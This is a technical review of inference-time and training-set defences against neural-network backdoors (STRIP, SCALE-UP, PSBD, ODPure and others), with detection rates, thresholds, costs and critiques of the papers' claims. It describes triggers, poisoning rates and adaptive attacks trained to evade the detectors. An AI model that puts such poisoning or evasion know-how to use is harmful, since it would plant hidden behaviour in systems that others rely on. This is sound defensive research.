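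Gao and colleagues also tested a large trigger, a picture of Hello Kitty overlaid on entire CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency. The attack success rate was 99.98% and clean accuracy was 86%. The highest entropy among triggered images was 0.0024 bits and the lowest among clean images was 0.0035, so a threshold between them would separate the two groups perfectly. That gap is very narrow, but the threshold does not have to fall inside it. Any threshold above 0.0024 catches all the triggered images, and the usual thresholds are much higher, which causes a few false alarms.

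Two other methods from the same period have trouble with large triggers. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that every input can be moved into with an unusually small change, so it can miss a trigger that makes a large change. SentiNet cuts out the region of an image that most influences the prediction and pastes it onto other images, so a large region covers most of the image underneath. STRIP doesn't need to locate the trigger, so the trigger's size matters less.

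Gao and colleagues also ran STRIP on their CIFAR-10 models with ten triggers shaped like the digits 0 to 9. When each trigger led to a different class, all ten attacks succeeded every time. STRIP made no mistakes for most classes, and in the worst case, the airplane class, it missed 0.1% of triggered images at an FPR of 0.5%. When all ten triggers led to the same class, STRIP again made no mistakes. These results are expected because STRIP tests one input at a time, so only the trigger in that input matters. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, compares the classes with each other, and according to Gao and colleagues it stops being effective when more than about 37% of the classes have a backdoor.

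All these triggers work on any image. STRIP has more difficulty with the backdoor that works on only seven of the ten classes and with a model that Gao and colleagues trained to disguise its entropy.

### How many blends, and what they cost

The score of an input depends partly on which images the defender draws. Using more blends reduces this variation, but each one requires another prediction. Gao and colleagues varied the number of blends, *N*, from 2 to 100 on the traffic signs and found that about 10 were enough. From that number up, the highest score of a triggered input was always below the lowest score of a clean one.

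A defender without triggered images cannot check this directly, so the STRIP paper proposes increasing *N* until the standard deviation of the clean scores levels off. Some of the variation remains however many blends are used, because some clean images really do score higher than others. The rest comes from the random choice of images to blend, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*.

Suppose that clean traffic signs have a mean score of 0.53 bits, that the real differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.19, and that the entropy of a single blend of the same sign varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of the scores is then √(0.19² + 0.3²/*N*), and the threshold for an FPR of 1% changes as follows:

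| Blends (*N*) | Standard deviation of clean scores | Threshold (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.082 |

With two blends the threshold is negative, so the test can't flag anything. With 10 the threshold is usable, and with 100 it is roughly twice as high. The higher threshold helps if some triggered inputs score slightly above zero, but makes no difference if they all score close to zero. The right number of blends therefore depends on the trigger as well as the clean images, and the levelling off shows only that more blends would have little effect on the clean scores. The result for 10 blends comes from one trigger on one image collection, while the digit and CIFAR-10 results above all used 100.

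Gao and colleagues timed the test on the traffic-sign model with a Tesla K80 graphics card. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds. Making ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025, so the test added 6.125 milliseconds. They describe this as 1.32 times the original time, which is correct for the test alone. If the system runs the prediction and then the test, an answer takes about 10.8 milliseconds, or 2.3 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

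Ten predictions took little longer than one because a graphics card can process many images at once, and a single image leaves most of the card idle. A busy server has no idle capacity, so classifying 11 images for every one it receives would take up to 11 times as much computation, or 101 times with *N* = 100. Gao and colleagues suggest running the blends in parallel on several copies of the model, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

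## Other things to perturb: brightness, words, sound and the network itself

STRIP blends images, so it cannot test text, and it needs the model's probabilities, which some services do not return. Any other perturbation can replace blending if it changes the model's answer on clean inputs but leaves the trigger working.

| What the defender disturbs | What the defender measures | What the defender needs |
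|---|---|---|
| Words in a text, or the sound of a recording | Average entropy of the predictions | Output probabilities, some clean texts or recordings |
| Brightness of an image | Share of copies that keep their label | Predicted labels |
| Units inside the network | Fall in confidence | The network itself, some clean images without labels |
| Parameters inside the network | Steadiness of the confidence | The network itself |
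| Image quality, through blur, noise or simulated weather | How unevenly the damage affects the prediction | The model's predictions |

### Replacing words and mixing sounds

Nobody can add two sentences together as if they were photographs. In a follow-up to STRIP, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, therefore replace words instead. They call the extended test STRIP-ViTA, for vision, text and audio. To test a text, the defender takes these steps:

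1. Make *N* copies of the text.
2. For each copy, draw a clean text at random and rank its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in others.
3. Put the top-ranked words in place of randomly chosen words in the copy, until 70% of its words are new.
4. Score the copies by their average entropy and flag the text if the score is too low, as in STRIP.

Words with a high TF-IDF are the most informative about a text's subject, so they disturb the copy more than words like "the" do. The defender sets the threshold by ranking the scores of clean texts.

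The triggers were sets of unrelated words in fixed positions. In a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the trigger was seven words, including "jerky" and "radiant", in a 100-word text. In a model that sorts complaints about financial products into ten classes, it was ten words in a 150-word text.

When 70% of the words in a film review are replaced, a copy keeps on average only about two of the trigger's seven words, and about 7% of copies lose all seven. The test therefore works only if part of the trigger can set off the backdoor. This probably explains why Gao and colleagues missed fewer triggered texts as they lengthened the trigger from one word to 15. A one-word trigger disappears from 70% of the copies, so most of them look like copies of a clean text. It also succeeded less often as an attack, 70% of the time compared with 98% for two words.

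The film reviews posed another problem because they have only two classes. If the replacement words come from a review of the same class, the prediction is unlikely to change. Drawing the words only from reviews of the class the model did not predict cut the share of missed triggered reviews from 10.3% to 2.05%, at a false positive rate of 3%.

Sound is easier, because a defender can add two recordings just as they add two images. The test recordings were one-second clips of the spoken digits zero to nine, and the trigger was a burst of random noise. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that the test missed at four preset FPRs. The figures for sound exclude triggered recordings on which the backdoor failed. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, and a CNN looks for local patterns.

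| Data and network | FPR 5% | FPR 3% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, CNN | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Spoken digits, CNN on the raw sound | 2.40% | 3.55% | 5.35% | 8.05% |
| Spoken digits, CNN on a spectrogram | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.75% | 9.25% |

STRIP missed no triggered CIFAR-10 images at a false positive rate of 1%, so text and sound are clearly harder. A defender who wants to miss fewer than one triggered input in 20 has to reject about 3% to 5% of clean ones.

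The abstract makes the results look slightly better than they are. It gives average miss rates of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at an FPR of 3%, but the averages of the rows above are 1.9% and 4.5%. The 1.1% matches the average without the LSTM that sorts complaints, and the 3.55% is the result for one of the two sound networks. The abstract also reports that the test always achieves an FPR and a miss rate of 0% on images. But when Gao and colleagues tried the test on a backdoored image model published by the Neural Cleanse team, it missed 7.3% of triggered images at an FPR of 3%. They attribute this to the model's attack success rate of 97.44%, compared with 100% for their own image models.

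In the image test, the pictures used for blending need not resemble the input, so a defender can use any clean ones at hand. Traffic signs worked for testing a CIFAR-10 model, and CIFAR-10 photographs worked for testing a traffic-sign model, with no errors among 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs.

### Multiplying the brightness

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a test for customers who send inputs to someone else's model and get back only a label. They multiply every pixel of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cut off any value above the maximum brightness, and ask the model to classify the five copies. The score is

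SPC(*x*) = (number of copies with the same label as *x*) / (number of copies).

Scaled prediction consistency (SPC) is the fraction of an image's brightened copies that the model gives the same label as the original. If the model classifies an image and four of its five brightened copies as ships, the score is 0.8. The defender flags the image if its score is above a threshold. With five copies, only six scores are possible, so the defender can adjust the FPR only coarsely by changing the threshold.

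Multiplying pixel values by 11, on a scale from 0 to 1, turns every pixel brighter than 0.09 into 1. Most of the detail in an ordinary photograph disappears, and the model's answer usually changes. A black-and-white trigger is unaffected, because 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. Other triggers change, but earlier work had found that brightening the trigger does not weaken a backdoor and may even strengthen it. A defender does not know where the trigger is, so Guo and colleagues brightened the whole image.

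They also give a theoretical argument, which replaces the neural network with a simpler model called kernel regression. This model classifies an input by a weighted vote of all training images, in which nearer images count for more. Suppose that half of the training images are poisoned. Take a triggered input, multiply its pixels by *n*, and compare its distance from a clean training image and from a poisoned copy of that image. The two training images differ only where the trigger is, so only those pixels matter. For a trigger pixel of brightness *t* that covers a clean pixel of brightness *v*, the squared distance to the clean image exceeds the squared distance to the poisoned copy by

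(*nt* − *v*)² − (*nt* − *t*)² = (*t* − *v*)² + 2(*n* − 1)*t*(*t* − *v*).

Guo and colleagues assume that the last term averages to about zero. The difference is then positive, so the poisoned copies are nearer and carry more than half of the vote. The model therefore keeps choosing the target class no matter how large *n* is.

The assumption is harmless for a white trigger pixel, because *t* − *v* cannot be negative, but it can fail for other colours. For example, a dark grey trigger pixel of 0.2 over a bright pixel of 0.8, multiplied by 3, gives 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12, so the clean image is nearer. The proof also leaves out the cut-off at maximum brightness and requires a poisoning rate close to 50%, while the experiments used 5% to 10%. The proof makes the effect plausible but doesn't guarantee it for any real network.

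The experiments are stronger evidence. Guo and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A perfect test scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, including results for a variant that adds increasingly strong random noise instead of raising the brightness.

| Trigger | STRIP | Random noise | SCALE-UP |
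|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.989 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| Patch, poisoned images keep their correct labels | 0.941 | 0.816 | 0.947 |
| Patch that changes place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.969 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.816 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.497 | 0.918 |
| Different faint noise in each image | 0.498 | 0.421 | 0.945 |

SCALE-UP and STRIP are about equally good at finding patches. On the last two triggers, STRIP and the noise variant do no better than guessing, while SCALE-UP still works well. SCALE-UP also did much better against a backdoor that works only on images of one class, with an AUROC of 0.971 compared with 0.617 for STRIP. When run on all copies at once, SCALE-UP took only about 5% longer than an ordinary prediction.

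Clean images from some classes keep their predicted label under brightening more often than those from others. Guo and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses clean images from each class to adjust the score for the predicted class. With 100 images per class, it raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet. The small gain on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, required 20,000 clean images.

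Guo and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in SCALE-UP. The model must have learned the trigger very thoroughly, so detection may get much worse when the attack success rate is low. In a test with only 0.4% poison, the trigger worked on fewer than 70% of images. The AUROC was above 0.95 for the images on which the trigger worked, but only a little over 0.8 for all triggered images. SCALE-UP may also fail on simple tasks such as MNIST and GTSRB. Guo and colleagues suspect that models learn such uniform images so thoroughly that clean ones also keep their labels when brightened.

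They also built an adaptive attack, which trains the model to give brightened triggered images their correct labels. This lowered the test's AUROC to 0.467, slightly worse than chance. An attacker who can only supply data could probably do the same by adding such images, correctly labelled, to the training set. But after the adaptive training, a little random noise on the input stopped the backdoor working in many cases. A defender could also add such noise to every input, at least until attackers train against that too.

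### Switching off parts of the network

Brightening, blending and word replacement can all destroy the trigger along with the rest of the input. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the input unchanged and perturbs the model with dropout, which sets a random share of a network's units to zero. Engineers normally use dropout during training, to keep the network from relying too much on any one unit, and turn it off afterwards. *PSBD* instead uses it after training.

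Their method, Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection, looks for poisoned examples in a training set, so the defender first trains a model on the suspect data. The defender also needs clean images that the model has not trained on, though these don't need labels. In the experiments, the number of clean images was 5% of the training set's size, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues first tried a common method, classifying each image several times with dropout on and taking the standard deviation of the model's confidence. A model learns a trigger more easily than the content of a photograph, so they expected its confidence to vary less on triggered images. It did for patch triggers, but at some stages of training it varied at least as much on images warped by WaNet as on clean ones. They then tripled the brightness, as in SCALE-UP, before applying dropout, but this further shrank the gap between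 clean and WaNet images.

Clean and triggered images did differ in how often dropout changed the predicted label. Li and colleagues define the shift ratio as the share of predictions with dropout that differ from the prediction without it. At a suitable dropout rate, the ratio on CIFAR-10 was around 0.8 for clean images and close to zero for triggered ones. Nearly all the clean images whose label changed moved to the attacker's target class.

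Li and colleagues attribute this to "neuron bias". Training on poisoned data builds strong connections between many units and the target class. A clean image normally has enough distinctive features to outweigh these connections, but dropout removes many of those features, and the model then predicts the target class. The model already assigns a triggered image to that class, so its label stays the same. In support, they found that the features the last layer extracts from a clean image and from its triggered version differed clearly without dropout and were almost identical with it. The explanation is less convincing on Tiny ImageNet, where clean images mostly moved to a class other than the target, although the method still worked.

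The final score measures how far the confidence falls. Let *c* be the class that the model predicts for *x* without dropout, P_c(*x*) its confidence in that class, and P_c⁽ⁱ⁾(*x*) its confidence in the same class on the *i*th of *k* predictions with dropout. The Prediction Shift Uncertainty is

PSU(*x*) = P_c(*x*) − (1/*k*) × (P_c⁽¹⁾(*x*) + … + P_c⁽ᵏ⁾(*x*)).

A low PSU is suspicious. The score is the confidence without dropout minus the average confidence with it, although the abstract calls it a variance. Suppose a clean image has a confidence of 0.95 without dropout and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 with it, while a triggered image has 1.00 without dropout and 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 with it. The standard deviation of the three dropout values is about 0.01 for both images, but the PSU is 0.93 for the clean image and 0.02 for the triggered one. One reason the standard deviation failed may be that clean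 images all move firmly to the target class.

The defender has no known poisoned examples for choosing the dropout rate, so Li and colleagues compare the shift ratio of the clean validation images with that of the whole training set. They look for a rate at which the validation ratio is close to 0.8 and exceeds the training ratio by as much as possible. Poisoned images lower the training ratio because their predicted labels rarely change.

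The signal is weak when little of the training data is poisoned. If clean images have a shift ratio of 0.80 and poisoned ones have a ratio of 0, the training set's ratio is 0.72 at a poisoning rate of 10% but 0.792 at 1%. At 1%, the training set's ratio is only 0.008 below that of clean images, which is about as large as the sampling error with 2,500 validation images. The method still found 98% of the poisoned images in one CIFAR-10 test with 1% poison, so the dropout rate evidently does not have to be exact.

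The threshold is the 25th percentile of the PSU scores of the clean validation images. If clean training images scored the same as the validation images, the test would flag a quarter of them. The average FPR in the experiments was lower, between 12% and 19% on the three image collections, but the defender still loses a good part of the clean data. The rate is probably lower because the model was fitted to the training images, so it starts out more confident about them and its confidence has further to fall.

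Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds a term to the training objective that keeps the PSU low for every image. The method still found at least 96.7% of the poisoned images, with an FPR of 11% to 16%, partly because the selection procedure raised the dropout rate from 0.7 to 0.8. This was not a very strong attack, since the extra term applied only once every 50 training steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation has little theory behind it and that they have not tried larger datasets or vision transformers, a newer type of image model.

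*IBD-PSC* (2024) combines the ideas of SCALE-UP and PSBD by multiplying the network's parameters instead of the image's pixels. It changes only some of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, and an algorithm chooses how many. The model's confidence stays steady for triggered images but not for clean ones. The defender needs access to the parameters, so a customer who sees only labels can't run the test. *IBD-PSC* reports tests against thirteen attacks and resistance to adaptive ones.

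### Blur, noise and weather

STRIP and its relatives assume that a trigger withstands disturbance better than the ordinary content of an image. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, find that this depends on the type of disturbance. They study object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. A backdoor can make the model misclassify an object, miss one or detect one that isn't there.

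Zeng and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that makes people disappear and damaged its triggered input images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and changes in contrast. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on undamaged images and 34.5% of the time under moderate defocus blur, but a change in contrast hardly affected it. Accuracy on clean objects fell similarly under every kind of damage. Because blur often disabled the trigger, a blurring test that relied on the trigger surviving would have mistaken many triggered images for clean ones.

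*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this unevenness to detect triggered inputs to image classifiers. An input is suspect if its prediction holds under one kind of damage but changes under another. The defender doesn't need to know in advance which kind of damage breaks the trigger, but does need to try enough kinds.

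Zeng and colleagues use the same unevenness to repair images instead of flagging them, because a self-driving car cannot simply discard what its camera sees. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Damage the image in 15 ways at three strengths each, which gives 45 copies.
2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned what natural pictures look like.
3. Run the detector on all 45 copies and group the boxes that agree in class and position. Keep one box from each group that forms a dense enough cluster, normally with at least ten boxes, and discard the rest.

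The table gives the results for YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on the COCO collection of photographs. The last two columns are for triggers that Zeng and colleagues chose to defeat their own defence.

| Attack | Success before, chessboard trigger | Success after, chessboard trigger | Success after, Poké Ball sticker | Success after, plain white patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an object's class | 94.6% | 1.5% | 31.1% | 62.3% |
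| Make an object disappear | 99.9% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 56.4% |
| Invent an object | 99.8% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 57.0% |

The plain white patch survived best. It has no fine detail for the damage to destroy, and the diffusion model may treat it as part of the scene. Zeng and colleagues write that the defence still cuts the success rate of this attack by more than 60%, but their detailed results show no reduction that large. On COCO, for example, the success rate of the class-changing attack fell from 95.0% to 62.3%, a drop of about a third.

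Even the chessboard trigger was harder to break than the word "fragile" suggests. When Zeng and colleagues left out the restoration step, the disappearance attack still succeeded 94.5% of the time on COCO. The missing people must have reappeared in too few of the 45 damaged copies to form a group, either because the trigger survived most kinds of damage or because the damage hid the people. Most of the protection therefore came from combining damage with restoration.

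The procedure takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, almost all of it spent running the diffusion model. Zeng and colleagues recommend it for tasks that can wait, such as safety audits and cleaning datasets. At that speed, a collection of 50,000 images would take nearly nine days.

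## Scoring and cleaning a whole training set

A defender who holds the training data can run the perturbation tests on every example in it, delete those that look poisoned and train again. The steps are:

1. Train a model on all the suspect data. The defender uses this scoring model only to compute scores and then discards it.
2. Score every training point, for example by STRIP's average entropy or by PSBD's fall in confidence under dropout.
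3. Score the images of the trusted set in the same way, and derive a threshold from their scores.
4. Remove every training point on the suspicious side of the threshold.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the rest. Continuing to train the scoring model could preserve its backdoor.
6. Check the new model's accuracy, and test whether a backdoor has survived.

This takes two trainings, while five trials of RONI on CIFAR-10 would take 250,005. Scoring can still be slow. With 100 blends per image, STRIP makes 5 million predictions for 50,000 images, the equivalent of 100 passes through the training set. PSBD makes 200,000 predictions with three dropout runs.

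### The scoring model has to learn the backdoor

A perturbation test detects predictions that the trigger controls. If the scoring model has not learned to respond to the trigger, a poisoned image scores like a clean one. Li and colleagues saw this in a model trained only on clean data, where dropout changed the labels of triggered and clean images at similar rates. The defender therefore wants the scoring model to learn any backdoor as thoroughly as possible.

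Researchers can confirm that the scoring model has learned the backdoor, because they know the trigger. *RPP* states this as an assumption, and its main comparison uses only poisoned sets with an attack success rate above 90%. *SCR* requires 80% and leaves out three attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet that fell short. A real defender has no trigger to test with, and the scoring model may have learned the backdoor badly.

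Missing such a backdoor would be harmless if the final model also failed to learn it, but the scoring model and the final model may differ. Li and colleagues needed data augmentation (random changes to the training images) to raise the success rate of one attack, Adaptive-Blend, above 85%. A defender who used augmentation only for the final model might therefore score the data with a model that had barely learned the backdoor, then train another that learned it well. Training both models the same way reduces this risk.

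### Setting the threshold on trusted data

*RPP* adds random noise to an image and measures how far the class probabilities move. Its threshold is stricter than PSBD's 25th percentile. With 100 trusted images and a 5% target for the false positive rate (FPR), the threshold is the sixth-lowest of their scores. Its theorem limits the FPR to at most 5% + 1/101, or about 6%.

In the paper's tests on slightly uneven CIFAR-10 data, however, the FPR ranged from 3.2% to 24.7% and exceeded 6% for seven of ten attacks. The theorem assumes that clean images under test follow the same distribution as the trusted ones. Training images probably follow a different one, because the scoring model has already fitted them and its predictions on them change less under noise. The share of clean training points lost will therefore probably differ from the share chosen on the trusted set.

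### The comparison in the PSBD paper

Li and colleagues tested STRIP, SCALE-UP and PSBD on training sets with seven kinds of poison, using ResNet-18 as the scoring model. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 2% on Tiny ImageNet. Each entry gives the TPR, then the FPR.

| Data and attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | PSBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets (patch) | 100% / 11.3% | 100% / 20.5% | 100% / 10.4% |
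| CIFAR-10, Blend (faint picture over the image) | 99.3% / 11.8% | 93.9% / 24.4% | 100% / 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TrojanNN (computed pattern) | 99.6% / 11.2% | 92.1% / 22.7% | 98.3% / 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Label-Consistent (correct labels) | 99.4% / 11.7% | 88.9% / 23.7% | 99.2% / 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet (warp) | 5.0% / 10.1% | 86.9% / 25.1% | 100% / 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA (different noise in each image) | 77.4% / 12.0% | 93.9% / 29.0% | 100% / 11.3% |
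| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend (faint picture, some labels left correct) | 1.4% / 6.9% | 72.1% / 25.7% | 98.2% / 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 68.9% / 10.7% | 89.9% / 24.4% | 99.4% / 13.6% |
| GTSRB, average | 61.4% / 9.9% | 45.4% / 33.8% | 95.5% / 19.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, average | 53.8% / 9.5% | 72.2% / 25.1% | 92.9% / 12.1% |

STRIP's average on CIFAR-10 is misleading because the test found more than 99% of the poison in four attacks and almost none in two. It did worse than chance on Adaptive-Blend, where random flagging at the same 6.9% FPR would have caught about 6.9% of the poison, so triggered images must have looked less suspicious than clean ones.

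The table comes from PSBD's designers, and the three tests run at different FPRs, which makes their TPRs hard to compare. PSBD's lead also shrinks when less of the data is poisoned. When Li and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 5% on CIFAR-10, STRIP had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than PSBD on BadNets, Blend and TrojanNN. On Blend, STRIP had a TPR of 98.4% and an FPR of 11.4%, compared with 89.9% and 17.6% for PSBD.

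Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues say they reused the Adaptive-Blend results in the 5% comparison, but SCALE-UP's TPR on Tiny ImageNet is 65.1% in one table and 50.5% in the other.

### Tests by other groups

Two papers from 2026 repeat parts of this comparison. *RPP* tests STRIP and SCALE-UP, and *SCR* tests PSBD. Both propose their own detectors, which creates an incentive to find weaknesses in the older ones, and neither reproduces the original set-up exactly. The *RPP* figures below are for CIFAR-10 with the largest class twice the size of the smallest. *SCR* used poisoning rates of 1% or 5%.

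| Attack on CIFAR-10 | STRIP, Li and colleagues | STRIP, *RPP* | PSBD, Li and colleagues | PSBD, *SCR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 11.3% | 90.2% / 18.9% | 100% / 10.4% | 100% / 11.3% |
| Blend | 99.3% / 11.8% | 77.8% / 26.3% | 100% / 13.5% | 91.8% / 21.3% |
| ISSBA | 77.4% / 12.0% | 40.2% / 22.8% | 100% / 11.3% | 100% / 13.5% |
| WaNet | 5.0% / 10.1% | 10.5% / 33.2% | 100% / 11.6% | 99.0% / 22.7% |
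| Adaptive-Blend | 1.4% / 6.9% | 80.9% / 26.3% | 98.2% / 18.4% | 90.4% / 21.5% |

*RPP* confirms that STRIP misses WaNet, and *SCR* confirms that PSBD catches it. But on Adaptive-Blend, Li and colleagues found that STRIP did worse than chance, while *RPP* reports a TPR of 80.9%. *RPP* used a looser threshold, which flagged almost four times as many clean images. That explains part of the gap, but a looser threshold alone could not raise a below-chance result to 80.9%, so the poisoned images or the blending must have differed as well.

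*SCR* also tested PSBD on attacks that the PSBD paper did not include. PSBD found only 2.6% of the poison from SIG (which adds a wave pattern to images of the target class), 14.1% from COMBAT and 0.2% from BAAT (which uses natural attributes as triggers). All three attacks leave the labels correct. Over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, PSBD had an average TPR of 74.1% and an average FPR of 19.9%. Its average TPR was below 55% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. *SCR* gave PSBD 30 clean images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues had used 2,500. The smaller clean set may explain some of the drop in performance.

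Uneven class sizes make detection harder. In *RPP*'s tests, STRIP's TPR on BadNets fell from 90.2% to 49.5% and its FPR rose to 22.4% when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest.

### What the rates mean for 50,000 images

The next table converts the CIFAR-10 rates of Li and colleagues into image counts. BadNets and WaNet each poison 5,000 of the 50,000 images, and Adaptive-Blend poisons 500.

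| Attack | Test | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Poisoned images left | Poisoning rate after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | STRIP | 5,000 | 5,085 | 0 | 0% |
| BadNets | SCALE-UP | 5,000 | 9,225 | 0 | 0% |
| BadNets | PSBD | 5,000 | 4,680 | 0 | 0% |
| WaNet | STRIP | 250 | 4,545 | 4,750 | 10.5% |
| WaNet | SCALE-UP | 4,345 | 11,295 | 655 | 1.9% |
| WaNet | PSBD | 5,000 | 5,220 | 0 | 0% |
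| Adaptive-Blend | STRIP | 7 | about 3,400 | 493 | 1.1% |
| Adaptive-Blend | SCALE-UP | about 360 | about 12,700 | about 140 | 0.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | PSBD | 491 | about 9,100 | 9 | 0.02% |

STRIP leaves the WaNet and Adaptive-Blend sets with a slightly higher proportion of poisoned images than before, because it removes a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. PSBD removes nearly all the Adaptive-Blend poison but discards about 19 clean images for each poisoned one.

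Whether the remaining poison is enough depends on the attack. Nothing in the table suggests that 493 of 500 Adaptive-Blend images would work much worse than all of them. The 140 that SCALE-UP leaves are harder to judge. Li and colleagues had to raise the poisoning rate to 1% to make this attack succeed more than 85% of the time, which suggests that it weakens quickly below that rate. Some other attacks need very few poisoned images. *SCR* includes a BAAT attack on CIFAR-100 that poisons 0.1% of the data, or 50 images, and still meets the paper's 80% requirement. In *RPP*, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 18 images, gave a patch attack a success rate above 95% on a very uneven version of MNIST.

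Nine images are probably too few for Adaptive-Blend to work, though nobody has tested those nine. Removing only part of the poison can help. *SAGE* infers from its Tiny ImageNet results that the attack depends on keeping a large enough share of its poisoned images.

### What the lost clean images cost

If the 5,085 clean images that STRIP removes from the BadNets set came evenly from all ten classes, each class would shrink from about 4,500 clean images to about 4,000, and a model would probably lose little accuracy. Removing many more images could do more harm. One of the defences that *SAGE* tested discarded about 19,400 to 20,200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and in some runs fewer than 100 of those were poisoned. *SAGE* argues that papers should report the number of removed images along with the attack success rate, because two defences with the same success rate may have discarded very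 different amounts of data.

Losing clean images also does more harm when they come from one class. *SCR* first looks for a suspicious class and then removes images only from that class. Against BadNets at 1% poison, its FPR was 1.02%, so it removed about 505 clean images. If they all came from the target class, that class lost about a tenth of its clean images.

*SCR* measured the damage by retraining. The table gives averages over its CIFAR-10 attacks. In the random control, the researchers removed as many images from each class as *SCR* did, but chose them at random.

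| What the researchers removed | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images that *SCR* flagged | 94.61% | 92.95% | 0.54% |
| Exactly the poisoned images | 94.87% | 95.26% | 1.11% |
| Random images | 94.58% | 92.55% | 93.56% |
| Nothing, from a set that was never poisoned | 94.97% | 92.80% | Not applicable |

Compared with perfect removal, *SCR* lowered overall accuracy by 0.26 points but target-class accuracy by 2.3 points. The random control shows that the attack did not fail just because the class had become smaller. On Tiny ImageNet, random removal also cut target-class accuracy to 67.6%, against 88.2% after perfect removal. Each class there has only 500 images, so attackers can easily add more poisoned images than there are clean ones, and random deletion then removes most of the clean images too.

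Small differences in the accuracy of one class mean little on Tiny ImageNet, because its test set has 50 images per class and a single image changes that accuracy by two percentage points.

### Low scores on harmless images

Under STRIP, a harmless image gets a low score if the model still recognises it under a second image, as it might with a high-contrast picture of a ship on plain water. Under SCALE-UP, a harmless image gets a low score if it keeps its label when most of its detail turns white. Traffic signs may often keep their labels in this way, which would fit SCALE-UP's FPR of 33.8% on GTSRB.

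PSBD probably has a more serious problem with the target class. Dropout mostly shifted predictions for clean CIFAR-10 images to that class, so it should barely lower the model's confidence on clean images that already belong there, and their scores should be low. In the BadNets test, about 4,500 of the 45,000 clean images belonged to the target class, and PSBD flagged 4,680 clean images. If these were largely the same images, deleting the flagged images would leave the new model with almost no clean examples of that class.

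Li and colleagues report only overall rates, so this remains a guess, and it applies less to Tiny ImageNet, where clean images mostly moved to other classes. A defender can check it by counting the flagged images in each class before deleting any. A high count in one class does not prove that the class is full of poisoned images, because clean images of the target class would produce the same pattern, so someone has to look at the flagged images.

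Some flagged images carry the trigger but do no harm by themselves. In Li and colleagues' WaNet tests, the attacker added two triggered images with correct labels for every poisoned one. These images weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, so removing them but leaving the poisoned ones could strengthen the backdoor.

### Checking the cleaned model

Clean accuracy after retraining measures what the cleaning cost. It can't show that the backdoor is gone, because a backdoor hardly changes it.

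Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, recommend reporting how much a defence changes clean accuracy. Researchers usually measure this change from the poisoned model, so it combines the defence's effect on any model with the effect of removing the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) separates the two by applying the same defence to a twin model that was never poisoned. In its analysis of results from the toolkit BackdoorBench, the defence lowered the twin's clean accuracy by 1.98 points. Removing the backdoor accounted for only 0.36 points, with an error range that included zero.

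A defender usually has no clean version of the training set, but can run the cleaning method on clean data from a similar task to measure how much accuracy is lost. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports this test for its cleaning method, HARVEY. Running HARVEY on unpoisoned data lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.30 points for a smaller network on GTSRB.

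The attack success rate is the more important measure, but the defender needs a trigger to compute it. One can plant a trigger on purpose:

1. Stamp a pattern on a few hundred clean images, give them the label of one class and add them to the suspect data.
2. Run the whole procedure, and count how many planted images it removes.
3. Retrain on what is left, and measure how often the planted trigger still works.
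4. Take out all the planted images, including those that the test missed, before training the model that will go into use. Otherwise the defender has installed a backdoor of their own.

This can expose a mistake in the code or a scoring model that learned too little. But a planted trigger can make the cleaning look more effective than it is, because the defender chooses the trigger and will probably choose something simple. Suppose a set contains 5,000 WaNet images and the defender plants 500 images with a patch. At the rates in the PSBD paper, STRIP would remove nearly all of the planted images, and the patch would stop working after retraining, but about 4,750 WaNet images would remain in the data.

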